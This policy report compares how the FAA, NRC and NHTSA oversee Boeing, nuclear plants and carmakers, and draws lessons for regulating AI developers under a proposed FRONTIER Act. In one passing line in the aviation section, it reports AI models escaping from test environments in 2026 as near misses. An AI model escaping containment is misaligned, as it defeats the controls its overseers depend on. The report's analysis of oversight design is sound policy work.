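Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS, and requires the FAA to approve each employee who joins a delegated unit. Supervisors who interfere with those employees can face civil penalties, and workers who report violations are protected from retaliation. Before the FAA delegates checks on critical features, it must also review assumptions about how pilots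 will react.

These provisions closely match the failures on the MAX. The FAA had also changed its practice before the law passed. In November 2019 it took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for every MAX, and it kept the authority to make the compliance findings on the redesigned software, according to HSToday. It let the plane return to service in November 2020.

Congress soon softened one requirement. After two years, the law would have stopped the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished two new versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety features.

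Putting the law into practice also took time. The FAA did not issue its instructions on interference until September 2022, and Boeing did not publish an approved manual until June 2023. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined 34 reported cases of undue pressure. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open longer.

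In August 2023, FAA officials nevertheless asked to give Boeing back the power to certify its finished planes. The official who drafted the request saw steady improvement in quality, but the inspector general's analysis of the same data found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA could not produce any written criteria for the decision, and the managers behind the request did not know about the open pressure cases.

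On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had opened the panel, called a door plug, to repair damaged rivets and closed it without the bolts meant to hold it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed poor training, guidance and oversight at Boeing. It also listed the FAA's ineffective audits and enforcement as a contributing cause.

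Delegation alone doesn't explain this failure, because the FAA itself was issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate at the time. A federal inspector had approved this plane about two months earlier, when interior panels probably already covered the place where the bolts were missing. Taking back the final inspection could not make up for weak supervision of the earlier work.

The FAA carried out more than 300 audits at Boeing and its suppliers in three years, though its policy required only 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Inspectors chose which ones to examine, and examined them mostly during weekday first shifts. The audit database recorded the process only when inspectors found a violation, so the FAA could not tell which processes it had never checked.

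The FAA also accepted weak explanations. On at least three occasions, inspectors agreed that the root cause of a supplier's repeated violations was "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". They then approved changes to inspections instead of asking what was wrong with the company.

After the blowout, the FAA temporarily grounded similar planes, demanded an improvement plan within 90 days and capped MAX production at 38 a month. It also conducted a six-week audit, in which Boeing failed 33 of 89 product checks, *The New York Times* reported.

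The production cap was potentially a much stronger penalty than a fine. If a MAX sells for about $55 million after discounts, building four fewer a month delays roughly $220 million in revenue each month. But Boeing's own problems kept output below the cap of 38 a month until about May 2025, so the cap cost it little at first. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue, for violations that included Boeing pressing an authorized employee to approve a MAX that did not meet standards.

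The FAA has this power because a manufacturer needs its approval before each delivery. Under the FRONTIER Act, an AI developer would not need such approval to release a model.

### Delegation returns

Two weeks after proposing those fines, the FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787 again, alternating weeks with federal inspectors. In July 2026 it fully restored that authority. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that over eight months the agency had seen comparable production quality in the weeks Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks federal inspectors did.

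That is much better evidence than the FAA had in 2023, because it comes from comparing two sets of inspectors on the same production lines. But Boeing's inspectors knew the agency was comparing them with its own, and they may behave differently when a delivery is late and nobody is comparing them. The FAA says it will continue its audits and inspections.

The FAA has also relaxed Boeing's production limit, to 42 planes a month in 2025, and in May 2026 it backed an increase to 47. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that the aim was "not to soften" requirements but to be "more collaborative". OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) reports that in October the agency approved the MAX 10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, after thousands of hours of test flights. Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that Boeing must still pass an FAA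 audit before it delivers planes from a new production line and speeds up output. The FAA's oversight has not lapsed, because the agency still attaches conditions to Boeing's growth.

The FAA's staffing is a weaker point. The Transportation Department's acting watchdog told Congress in March 2026 that inspector shortages made it difficult for the agency to complete all required inspections. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, reports a 33 percent vacancy rate in the office that oversees United Airlines and says the agency sometimes inspects by video when an inspector should be there in person. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) adds that the travel budget is too small. These findings concern airline maintenance, so they do not show that the FAA's Boeing office is equally short-staffed.

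FAA managers may also still be discounting their own experts. In an audit of a risk in the MAX's engines, the inspector general found that the FAA board with the final say had not addressed every concern raised by the agency's accident investigators, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 remain open, including one on how the FAA should treat new technology in old designs, the central difficulty with MCAS.

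### Why flying became so safe

From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in an accident while operating more than 10 million flights a year. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per passenger had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. The US figures exclude the two MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the planes. The record worsened in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Even so, few dangerous technologies have become so much safer under any regulator.

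The FAA deserves only part of the credit. Engines became more reliable, and Western Europe's airlines also became very safe under other regulators. But federal rules clearly helped. After an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain in 1974, the FAA required large passenger jets to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and such crashes became much rarer.

This kind of learning works partly because an independent board, the NTSB, investigates accidents. The NTSB can demand evidence but cannot write rules or impose fines, and courts cannot use its official accident reports to decide damages, so companies and pilots have less reason to hide what happened. It is also separate from the FAA and can criticize the agency, as it did after the door plug failure. AI has no equivalent board, and under the FRONTIER Act the office that supervised developers would also review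 their incidents. Congress could create a separate board fairly cheaply, since the NTSB has only about 400 employees.

People in aviation also learn from events that hurt nobody. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within 10 days. Manufacturers can disclose problems on similar terms, and Boeing itself reported about 63 percent of the nearly 1,100 violations that the FAA handled in fiscal years 2021 through 2023.

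AI developers have near misses too, such as the models that escaped from test environments in 2026, but the FRONTIER Act would not give their engineers a protected reporting channel like NASA's. Reports also help only if the regulator reads and acts on them. Before the collision near Washington, federal data had recorded more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters came close to airliners around that airport, but the FAA did not move the helicopter route.

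Airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and crews, frighten away passengers and raise insurance costs. AI developers share some of these incentives, but a person harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered virus may never have used the model involved. Self-interest also does not protect people from a danger that managers fail to recognize. The MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by not telling pilots about MCAS.

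## Nuclear plants: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

If Congress designed any safety regulator to keep enforcing its rules under every president, it was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States, whereas the FAA lets Boeing's employees do much of its checking. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, and the industry pays most of the agency's costs. Until recently, the law also protected its commissioners from dismissal.

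### Splitting the regulator from the promoter

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both help private companies build nuclear plants and make sure the plants were safe. These duties conflicted, since a safety order could delay a reactor that the same agency had spent years promoting. At hearings in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems it had approved. Two years later Congress abolished the commission, giving its regulatory work to the new NRC and its promotional work to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

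Five commissioners lead the NRC. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the statute, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The NRC normally assigns at least two resident inspectors to each site. They can enter almost any part of the plant without notice, read the operator's internal reports and attend its meetings. The agency moves them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Specialists from regional offices also visit. Some proposals would place evaluators inside AI companies in much the same way.

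The NRC oversees a plant more closely as its performance falls. Since 2000 it has graded both inspection findings and figures that operators report, such as coolant leakage, as green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing danger. A plant with only green grades gets the standard inspections. A white grade brings an extra inspection, and worse grades bring larger teams and meetings with senior officials. At the last stage the NRC doesn't let the plant run.

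The NRC rarely orders a plant to shut down. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report from Congress's audit office, counts one such order in the agency's first 28 years. The NRC issued it in 1987, after finding operators asleep in the control room at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The low count doesn't mean the power is useless, because an owner that expects an order may shut down its plant first.

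Fees cover about $928 million of the NRC's $999 million budget for fiscal 2026, according to the agency's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The NRC expected to employ the equivalent of about 2,282 full-time staff that year. That is about 24 for each of the roughly 95 operating reactors, down from 28 in 2004, though many of these people regulate hospitals, fuel factories or proposed reactors. The reactor safety budget alone is about $5.5 million per reactor, more than half of what CAISSI receives to test all frontier models.

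Congress must still appropriate these fees to the NRC each year, unlike the accounting board's levy. The government shutdown that began in October 2025 kept the agency from completing some of that year's plant inspections.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In spring 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down to refuel at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise date in mid-February.

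In March, with the plant closed, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

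Inspectors at the plant had known of signs of a leak for years. FirstEnergy seldom had to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but then had to clean boric acid off them 28 times in less than three years. Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the two resident inspectors photographs of rust-colored deposits on the lid in 2000. The inspector told GAO that he did not recall them and would not have thought them significant.

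The inspectors had access but lacked the knowledge to interpret what they saw, and they did not pass all of it on to specialists who might have understood it. The regional office had gone for long periods without a senior engineer for the plant. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer and gave Davis-Besse only green grades from 2000 until it learned of the hole. It therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, which made it less likely to discover that the grades were wrong.

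The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Reducing unnecessary burdens on companies was one of the NRC's official goals at the time. The inspector general also found that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when the lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough.

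Meserve (2003), the commission's chairman, answered that four of the five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the staff had agreed unanimously that the plant could safely run until February, and that the cracks in the tubes turned out to be about as bad as the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole in the lid when the agency accepted the delay.

This makes it less likely that officials knowingly traded safety for money. But GAO, advised by three nuclear engineering and materials professors, found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even this underestimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepts. The NRC also took more than a year to explain the decision in writing. And because inspections are partly meant to find problems nobody has predicted, a correct forecast about the cracks is a weak defense of postponing an inspection.

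FirstEnergy also lost money by delaying. Replacement power during a routine shutdown cost about $550,000 a day, so the power for a separate two-week inspection would have cost roughly $8 million. After the discovery, the plant stayed closed for two years, at a cost of about $640 million.

The company had also misled the NRC. In the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admits that the government can prove its employees knowingly made false representations. The NRC (2006) had separately fined it $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. The NRC had two inspectors on site but still relied heavily on what the company told it.

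### What the states may still do

Ohio could not have ordered an earlier inspection on safety grounds. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, except for limited powers it has expressly given to the states. A state may not set its own radiation standards for a reactor even if the NRC has stopped enforcing the federal ones.

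California nevertheless won that case. Its law blocked new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The state argued that the law was about economics, because plants with nowhere to send their waste could become expensive to run, and the Court accepted that explanation. If judges read an AI law the same way, a state could refuse a data center because of electricity prices but not because of fears about the safety of the models inside.

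Lawsuits for damages also survived. Karen Silkwood, a technician at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated with plutonium in 1974 and died in a car crash days later. Her father sued, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages under state law. Kerr-McGee argued that the award amounted to state regulation of nuclear safety. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court acknowledged the tension between federal control of nuclear safety and state damages awards but ruled 5 to 4 that Congress had meant to tolerate it.

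That protection has since weakened. In 1988 Congress let companies move suits over nuclear accidents to federal court, and several appeals courts have held that federal dose limits determine whether a plant was careless. So if the NRC loosens a limit, victims may lose some of their claims. An AI law could guard against this with a clear savings clause.

States have a larger role outside reactors. About 40 have agreements with the NRC to license and inspect users of radioactive material, such as hospitals, under programs that must be compatible with federal standards. Congress could offer a similar arrangement to a state that built a competent AI office.

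### The case that the NRC was too slow

Supporters of reform argue that the NRC protected people from small radiation risks but left them exposed to the larger harms of burning coal and gas. In his May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump wrote that the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but that only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. He also objected that the NRC bills applicants by the hour, so they pay more when a review drags on.

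There is good evidence of delay. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. Hearings on disputed applications often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), an NRC announcement. Members of both parties wanted a faster agency. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the Senate passed 88 to 2, directed the NRC to work efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily.

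But regulation explains only part of the decline in construction. Utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s as demand grew more slowly than they expected and building costs rose. In the 2010s the NRC licensed several reactors that utilities never finished or even started. The complaint about fees is also overstated. Slow reviews don't increase the NRC's budget, because Congress sets the total and annual charges on existing licensees make up most of what hourly billing doesn't cover. However, this arrangement gives the agency little financial reason to hurry.

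Because the FRONTIER Act requires no approval before release, a slow AI office would delay the oversight while the models went on sale.

### The rewrite since 2025

The May 2025 order directed the NRC to revise all its regulations and issue the final versions within 18 months, by November 23, 2026. It set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor, called for staff cuts and required the agency to make its oversight of existing plants less burdensome. It also directed the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. This partly restores the double role of promoter and regulator that Congress ended in 1974, although Congress had already moved in the same direction with the ADVANCE Act.

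In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a legal cause. He had also ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. The NRC could still vote on safety rules, but its members now knew they could lose their jobs over how they voted.

The NRC told senators that 184 people had left between January 20 and the end of July 2025, not counting those who took the government's deferred resignation offer, which was open to every employee. In the first half of fiscal 2026, it hired 17 people and lost 289. Its projected workforce for the year was about 18 percent below the 2,792 listed in the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2025).

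GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, puts the net loss at about 500 people in two years. Most of the departures were voluntary retirements, and officials also blamed competition from industry, so the order was probably not the only cause. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC power to hire people directly, pay them more and award performance bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had used only the last of these, paying $335,000 in bonuses to 18 employees. Congress can give an AI office the same flexibility, but the office's managers would still have to use it.

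This smaller staff is carrying out an extensive revision of the NRC's rules. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Rep. Marcy Kaptur and Sen. Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. They asked whether anyone had studied the combined effect on safety. They were most worried about a July proposal to replace the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds.

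Much of the rewrite was unfinished in the autumn. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page licensing proposal from the summer as possibly the most consequential in a generation. The agency finalized its first major reactor rule under the order only in October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). That rule lets applicants use test data from Energy Department and military reactors, but they must still show that their own design is safe.

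Faster hearings followed on October 30. In November the NRC limited its independent advisory committee on reactor safety to novel and safety-significant issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. The committee's chairman supported the change. It is unclear how many of the 27 rulemakings the agency completed by the November 23 deadline.

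The NRC still inspects plants and can close them, and there is no public sign that American reactors have become more dangerous. But an increase in danger would be hard to detect this soon. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went undetected for at least four years while the plant kept its good reputation, so a mistake in the new oversight rules might not become visible until after the next presidential election.

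### Protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Hanson's dismissal appeared to violate the law as the courts then understood it. But on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected them. The majority reasoned that an agency uses the president's executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases or sues companies in the government's name, so the president must be able to remove its leaders at will.

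The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the NRC also writes binding rules and issues orders to companies, so its commissioners have almost certainly lost their protection too. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI regulator could not claim an exception on that ground because it would have no history.

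Congress therefore probably can't protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal if that person enforces rules against developers. The Court left open how far Congress can protect lower officials whom a department head appoints, such as the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. Its earlier decisions allowed such protection for officials with limited duties and no role in making policy. An Under Secretary who wrote rules and licensed auditors would not fit that description well, though a technical evaluator might fit it better.

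Congress could still control how the regulator makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, but either could stop a commission from enforcing the law. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump fired one of its members. Congress could require four votes out of five to weaken an AI audit rule or waive it for a company, but only a simple majority to enforce it. If the law required four votes even when seats were empty, firing the opposition members would make the rules harder to weaken. A president could still appoint a majority that brought no cases, and a regulator can change course quickly under new leaders, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did.

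Congress could also house some of the expertise itself. The *Slaughter* majority wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). An office modeled on GAO could examine AI developers and publish its findings even if the president objected to them, but it could not fine a company or suspend a model.

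The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue. Because a president cannot fire them, their power to sue now offers more protection from a change of president than any clause limiting the dismissal of federal regulators. Nuclear law gives the states no comparable power over reactor safety.

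## Cars: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration

A carmaker, unlike Boeing or the owner of a reactor, can sell a new model in the United States without federal approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for features like brakes, air bags and seat belts, and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. NHTSA buys and tests some models, but it mostly looks for problems once the cars are on the road. AI developers would be in a similar position under the FRONTIER Act.

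### How the agency looks for defects

A car can meet every federal standard and still be dangerous, because the standards cover only the hazards NHTSA has written rules about. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must therefore tell NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. NHTSA can order a recall, but carmakers usually agree to a recall before it does.

The agency learns about defects mainly from car owners, who sent it nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014. A 2000 law also requires manufacturers to send quarterly "early warning" data, which include every claim of a death or injury. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation screens the complaints and data, investigates the most worrying patterns and presses for recalls.

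This system needs few staff. In 2015 the office had 41 people to screen data, investigate and manage recalls for every make of car in the country, while the FAA's office for Boeing alone had 45. But the system works only if somebody notices the pattern of defects in the data.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In some small General Motors (GM) cars from the 2000s, a knee bumping the key ring could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped, the steering and brakes lost power assistance, and the air bags stopped working. NHTSA had been receiving evidence of the defect for more than ten years when GM began recalling the cars in February 2014.

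The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) counts about 9,300 owners' complaints about the recalled models, 15,600 field reports from GM and 2,000 reports of deaths or injuries. These covered all kinds of problems, but some described the defect exactly. In June 2005 an owner wrote to NHTSA that her Chevrolet Cobalt had shut off three times while she was driving. A service manager had reproduced the fault by hitting her keychain with his knee.

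Poor filing made the pattern harder to see. GM put similar reports about the switch under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and "Electrical", and NHTSA's contractors filed one 2003 complaint under headlights.

NHTSA probably had its best chance to catch the defect in 2007. A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal Cobalt crash concluded that the ignition switch had apparently slipped and kept the air bags from inflating. The trooper had found five complaints about the switch on NHTSA's website. GM gave the trooper's report to NHTSA, where two employees reviewed the file without noting the link between the switch and the air bags. NHTSA's crash investigators had suggested the same possible cause, but the defects office did not review their final report.

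That September a screener proposed an investigation into air bags that failed to inflate in Cobalts and Saturn Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November and did not record why. Staff later said the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road, because its members misunderstood how the air bags worked. One investigator had also calculated that complaints were about as common as for similar cars. That was a sensible check, but a normal complaint rate can hide a specific, fixable fault. The screener was supposed to keep watching for new cases but left in 2008, and nobody took over.

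The office lacked time and expertise. One employee spent roughly half his working day doing the first reading of about 330 complaints, or about 44 seconds on each. About 90 percent of complaints went no further. Three screeners assigned to air bags had no air bag training, and the people interpreting statistical tests had no background in statistics. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Word format that the office's software could not read, and the staff did not notice until after the recall.

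The office also relied on what its director called the "honor system". It had the power to inspect manufacturers' records to check their early warning data but had never used it. Staff told the inspector general that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". More reports would have helped little without people who could check and understand them.

A lawsuit by the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in her Cobalt in 2010, finally exposed the defect. According to CNNMoney's *How Brooke Melton's death led to the GM recall* (2014), an engineer hired by their lawyer's firm collected switches from cars and junkyards and found the problem.

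GM at first counted 13 deaths. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million (Los Angeles Times, *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million*, 2015). The ignition switch may not have caused all 124 deaths, because the fund did no technical evaluations and 61 percent of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as drunk driving or an unfastened seat belt (Autoblog, 2015). But the figure also leaves out any victims whose families never filed a claim.

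GM had also hidden what it knew, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. The largest civil penalty NHTSA could impose was $35 million, about two hours of GM's revenue.

### Three audits and what became of them

The 2015 audit was the second of three major reviews of the defects office in twelve years. The first followed Toyota's recall of nearly 8 million cars that could accelerate on their own.

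| Audit | Recommendations | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, after the Toyota recalls | 10 | NHTSA completed the agreed actions for all 10 by April 2015, but a later check found that it had adequately implemented only three |
| 2015, after the GM recalls | 17 | NHTSA promised to finish by June 2016 and had completed 12 by that November |
| 2023, on investigations | 12 | All were open when the audit came out, though NHTSA said it had already carried out most of them |

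The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (2016), a follow-up to the 2011 audit, found that NHTSA's investigations office had often written new procedures and then ignored them. Investigators were supposed to explain why a case was running late and get the director's approval. In a sample of 24 late preliminary investigations, 16 had no explanation and none had the director's approval. Investigators used a new checklist for evidence in only 4 of 42 cases. If Congress wants to know whether an AI regulator has fixed a weakness, it should have someone read the case files, because a new procedure is little evidence that staff follow it.

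NHTSA made more progress after the GM audit. By November 2016 it had given manufacturers a template for field reports, written a training plan and required managers to reassign a case when the person monitoring it left, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016). The recommendations still open were mostly about the statistics. NHTSA had concluded that the early warning data were not good enough to show which results pointed to a real defect.

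Investigations remained slow. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that 33 of 35 sampled investigations had missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617 days in the 2018–2019 sample and 296 days in the 2021 sample. These figures overstate the improvement because half of the 2021 investigations were still open. Staff's reasons for the delays included the time it took to reject petitions tactfully and a wish to keep good relations with manufacturers.

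Between 2016 and 2021 the divisions that investigate defects, manage recalls and analyze trends grew from 54 employees to 88, but their office opened no more preliminary evaluations or engineering analyses than before. The new employees may still have been useful, because a carmaker may agree to a recall before an investigation starts. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 88 investigations. The agency's deputy head said that it does not wait for an investigation to close before holding a manufacturer accountable (Insurance Journal, *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes*, 2023). That is a fair answer for cooperative companies, but the speed of an investigation matters most when a company denies that its product is defective, as an AI developer may well do.

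NHTSA has also been slow to write rules. Congress ordered 22 rules in 2012 and 2015, and GAO (2022) found that the agency had finished six by April 2022. The FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to write three rules.

### Lawsuits and the savings clause

Suits like the Meltons' are an important check on a regulator that examines so little in advance. The savings clause in the 1966 car-safety law is meant to preserve such suits, but the Supreme Court reached opposite results when it applied the clause in two cases about seat belts and air bags.

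Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no air bag. The federal standard required carmakers to fit air bags or other automatic protection in only some of their 1987 cars. In *Geier et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc., et al* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to block her claim despite the savings clause, because the claim conflicted with a federal purpose. The Transportation Department had wanted carmakers to introduce several devices gradually, and a state-law duty to install air bags in every such car would have defeated that plan.

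Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt with no shoulder strap. The federal standard let carmakers install either type of belt in that seat, so Mazda argued that *Geier* protected it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011), every participating justice ruled for the family. The department had allowed lap belts largely because belts with shoulder straps cost more, and it did not particularly want to preserve the choice. According to the National Law Journal's *High court allows state suits in seat belt cases*, Justice Stephen Breyer also gave weight to the government's view that the suit could proceed.

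A federal rule that offers options can therefore block a lawsuit if the agency considered the variety important in itself. Suppose an AI regulator let developers choose between two safeguards against biological misuse. A victim's ability to sue a developer for choosing the weaker one might depend on why the regulator had allowed it, and a later administration might describe that reason in a way that favored developers. Congress could prevent this by stating that the savings clause also applies to implied preemption.

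### Crash reports from automated cars

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. According to Mondaq, a company must report, for example, a crash in which someone died or went to the hospital and the system was on within the 30 seconds before the crash. Investigators get reports of individual crashes much sooner under this order than through the early warning data.

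A reporting requirement also creates a violation that is relatively easy to prove. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a GM subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and the company left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million. NHTSA had to prove only that the reports were incomplete, not that the driving software was defective. If an AI law required incident reports, its regulator could likewise penalize a company for incomplete reports without proving that its AI system was defective.

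NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one, and they no longer have to report some minor crashes involving driver assistance. The agency's chief counsel said manufacturers would "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Fewer trivial reports might also help the agency, which has struggled to read the ones it gets. A larger weakness is that the order covers only crashes. If a driverless car enters a closed construction zone and hits nothing, the company doesn't have to report it.

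The agency had about 800 employees before it cut jobs in February 2025. It told Carrier Management (2025) that it had grown by 30 percent under President Biden and was still considerably larger after the cuts than before that growth. The 30 percent figure implies that it started with about 615 employees. But more staff left later in 2025 through the government's resignation offer. Sen. Maria Cantwell called the losses a "gutting" of the agency, according to Transportation Today's *Congress members warn 'gutting' NHTSA puts Americans at risk*.

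NHTSA kept working. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses. On November 6, 2026, after learning of many more such incidents, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (NHTSA 2026).

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On November 30 it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and, separately, for failing to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one of the two problems had no fix yet.

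Waymo can update its whole fleet, whereas owners of ordinary cars often ignore recalls. GAO found that only 69 percent of vehicles recalled in 2018 had received repairs. An AI developer could similarly update a model on its own servers, though not copies that people had already downloaded. A regulator still needs skilled staff to check whether an update works.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

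By custom and statute, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, while states license drivers and decide who may use their roads. When software drives the car, these roles overlap. California requires companies to hold permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars.

On November 11, 2026, the DMV used that power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective measures. The June federal recall had not solved the problem, and the next recall came 19 days after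 California's ban.

Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applied only in California, and Waymo chose to stop elsewhere, though companies that want a single federal standard could point to this as an example of one state setting policy for the country.

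Waymo's overall safety record is very good, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the company's published comparisons. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare, at roughly 1.2 or 1.3 per 100 million miles of American driving. The ban could cause some injuries if passengers drive themselves on the freeway instead. But a particular fault that the company has failed to fix can endanger road workers even if its cars are safer on average, and Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets.

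California could act quickly because it had already issued a permit that it could restrict, and because the evidence came from public roads, some of it on video. The state issues no such permit for AI models, and its officials cannot watch a developer's internal tests.

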